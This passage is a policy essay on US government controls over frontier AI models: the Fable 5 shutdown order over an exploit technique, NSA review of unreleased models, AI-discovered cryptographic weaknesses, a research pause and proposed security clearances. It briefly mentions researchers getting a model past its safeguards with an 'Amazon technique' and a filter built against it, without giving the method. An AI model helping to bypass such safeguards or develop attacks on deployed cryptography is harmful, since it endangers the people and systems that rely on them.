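Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many of the weaker models its staff tested could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new, and the order had a negligible effect on what they could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but a group of security specialists who asked the government to reverse the order also argued that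 the technique worked on other models, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

The order had supporters in both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and agreed with the administration. Officials may also have had information they could not publish. But the government gave no public evidence at the time, so no one else could judge the decision.

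On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models, warn them quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, pay for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. As part of the promised warnings, officials will see Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models before the public does.

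OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Both companies wanted a regular procedure for such decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block an unsafe release if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

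The process has stayed largely hidden. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret system of regulation, although he approves of how officials and companies handled the case that came next.

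### The cryptography dispute

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing research on breaking codes. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither endangered any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called it the best possible time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was about to switch to new cryptographic methods and it helped to find the bad ones first.

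The next findings did affect systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI made them independently, during tests of models that neither company had released yet. Some of the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secure turned out to have weaknesses, and both companies told the government. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google was also making faster progress than it had expected.

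The NSA asked the companies to pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites unnamed sources who say that Anthropic has held back such work since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. It also reports that OpenAI paused, but VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company did. On December 2 the NSA and several technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic systems were weaker than believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

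Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

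The statement did not mention a pause. It cited an article by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and endorsed her argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the reports of a pause are right, the companies had privately stopped the research that they defended in the statement.

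Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing a discovery, which she distinguishes from slowing discovery itself. She says that people who find a weakness in a working system should coordinate with the authorities, and that defenders may need time to respond. But she argues that people trust modern cryptography because decades of open research and determined attacks have failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

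There is a good case for withholding the attack methods. A fix exists, but banks, governments and websites need years to install it, so publishing the methods now would mostly help attackers. Secrecy cannot protect everything, though, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages today and read them once it learns how.

The case for stopping the research is much weaker, because defenders also need to know whether the replacement standards are sound. On November 30 Anthropic published a new attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of these standards. Goldwasser says the attack would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten any system in use today. But a long pause in research would make it more likely that somebody finds a practical attack after the whole world has switched, when the damage would be far greater than if researchers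 had found it in 2026.

Goldwasser's distinction is still hard to apply because scientists make discoveries partly by reading each other's work. A company that hides its methods slows outside research even if its own continues. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which systems are weak, as the NSA announcement began to do, and share the methods with a few independent cryptographers who can check the claims and test the replacements.

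### Clearances for mathematicians?

Besides a pause, the NSA is considering mandatory government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, according to Geo News. It may also ask to see important results before anyone else, and limit what ordinary users can do with AI models in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The measures would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein sued over the right to publish his encryption program.

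Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot, and said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some people think Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the American lead in this field, although a Chinese laboratory would still have to look for the same weaknesses.

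Clearances would also exclude many of the best people, because American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. Another source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own discoveries if those were classified. The Fable 5 order similarly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from models they had helped to build.

The NSA advises Americans on protecting their data, but it also breaks other people's codes. These two jobs conflict here because a weakness is most valuable to a code-breaker while nobody else knows about it. An agency that sees every discovery first will sometimes have a reason to delay the warning. This time the NSA gave its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is to its credit, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would do so again.

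### Comparing conferences, companies and governments

| | Expertise | Accountability | Ability to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Strong on methods, weak on crime and weapons | Some publish their reviews, so outsiders can criticise them | Can reject a paper but not remove it from the internet |
| Companies | Know their own models best and can hire specialists | Answer mainly to owners and customers | Strong over staff and services, none over competitors |
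| US government | Has secret intelligence about threats and the NSA's code-breakers | Answers to courts, Congress and voters, but can classify its reasons | Strong inside the United States, weak abroad |

Conferences are the most open of the three and have the least power. Anyone can read the ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and argue with them, but a determined author can ignore them. Conferences can therefore do little to contain dangerous research, though they are a good place to teach researchers to recognise it. This limit matters less than it might seem, because most of the work they review is harmless.

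Companies can act earliest because they know about a dangerous ability before anyone else. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview without waiting for a law, and it could examine the model in ways no reviewer could. But the same authority lets a company suppress an embarrassing paper, and outsiders may never learn it existed. A company could make its restrictions more credible by publishing a list of the kinds of work it withholds, with reasons and a date for reconsidering each decision.

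Governments are best placed to settle cases where a company's interests differ from the public's, or where several companies have to wait for each other. The US government persuaded at least two competitors to stop the same research within weeks, which no conference or company could have done. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the government also made its worst mistake quickly. Classified intelligence sometimes justifies keeping the evidence secret, but not the rules. Officials could publish the standard they apply and let a judge with a clearance review the evidence, as American courts already do in some surveillance cases.

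None of the three controls laboratories in other countries. In cryptography, moving quickly to the new standards therefore matters more than secrecy, because each month of that work makes the hidden methods less useful to whoever finds them next. In biology, defences take much longer to develop, so countries would have to agree not to publish the most dangerous findings.
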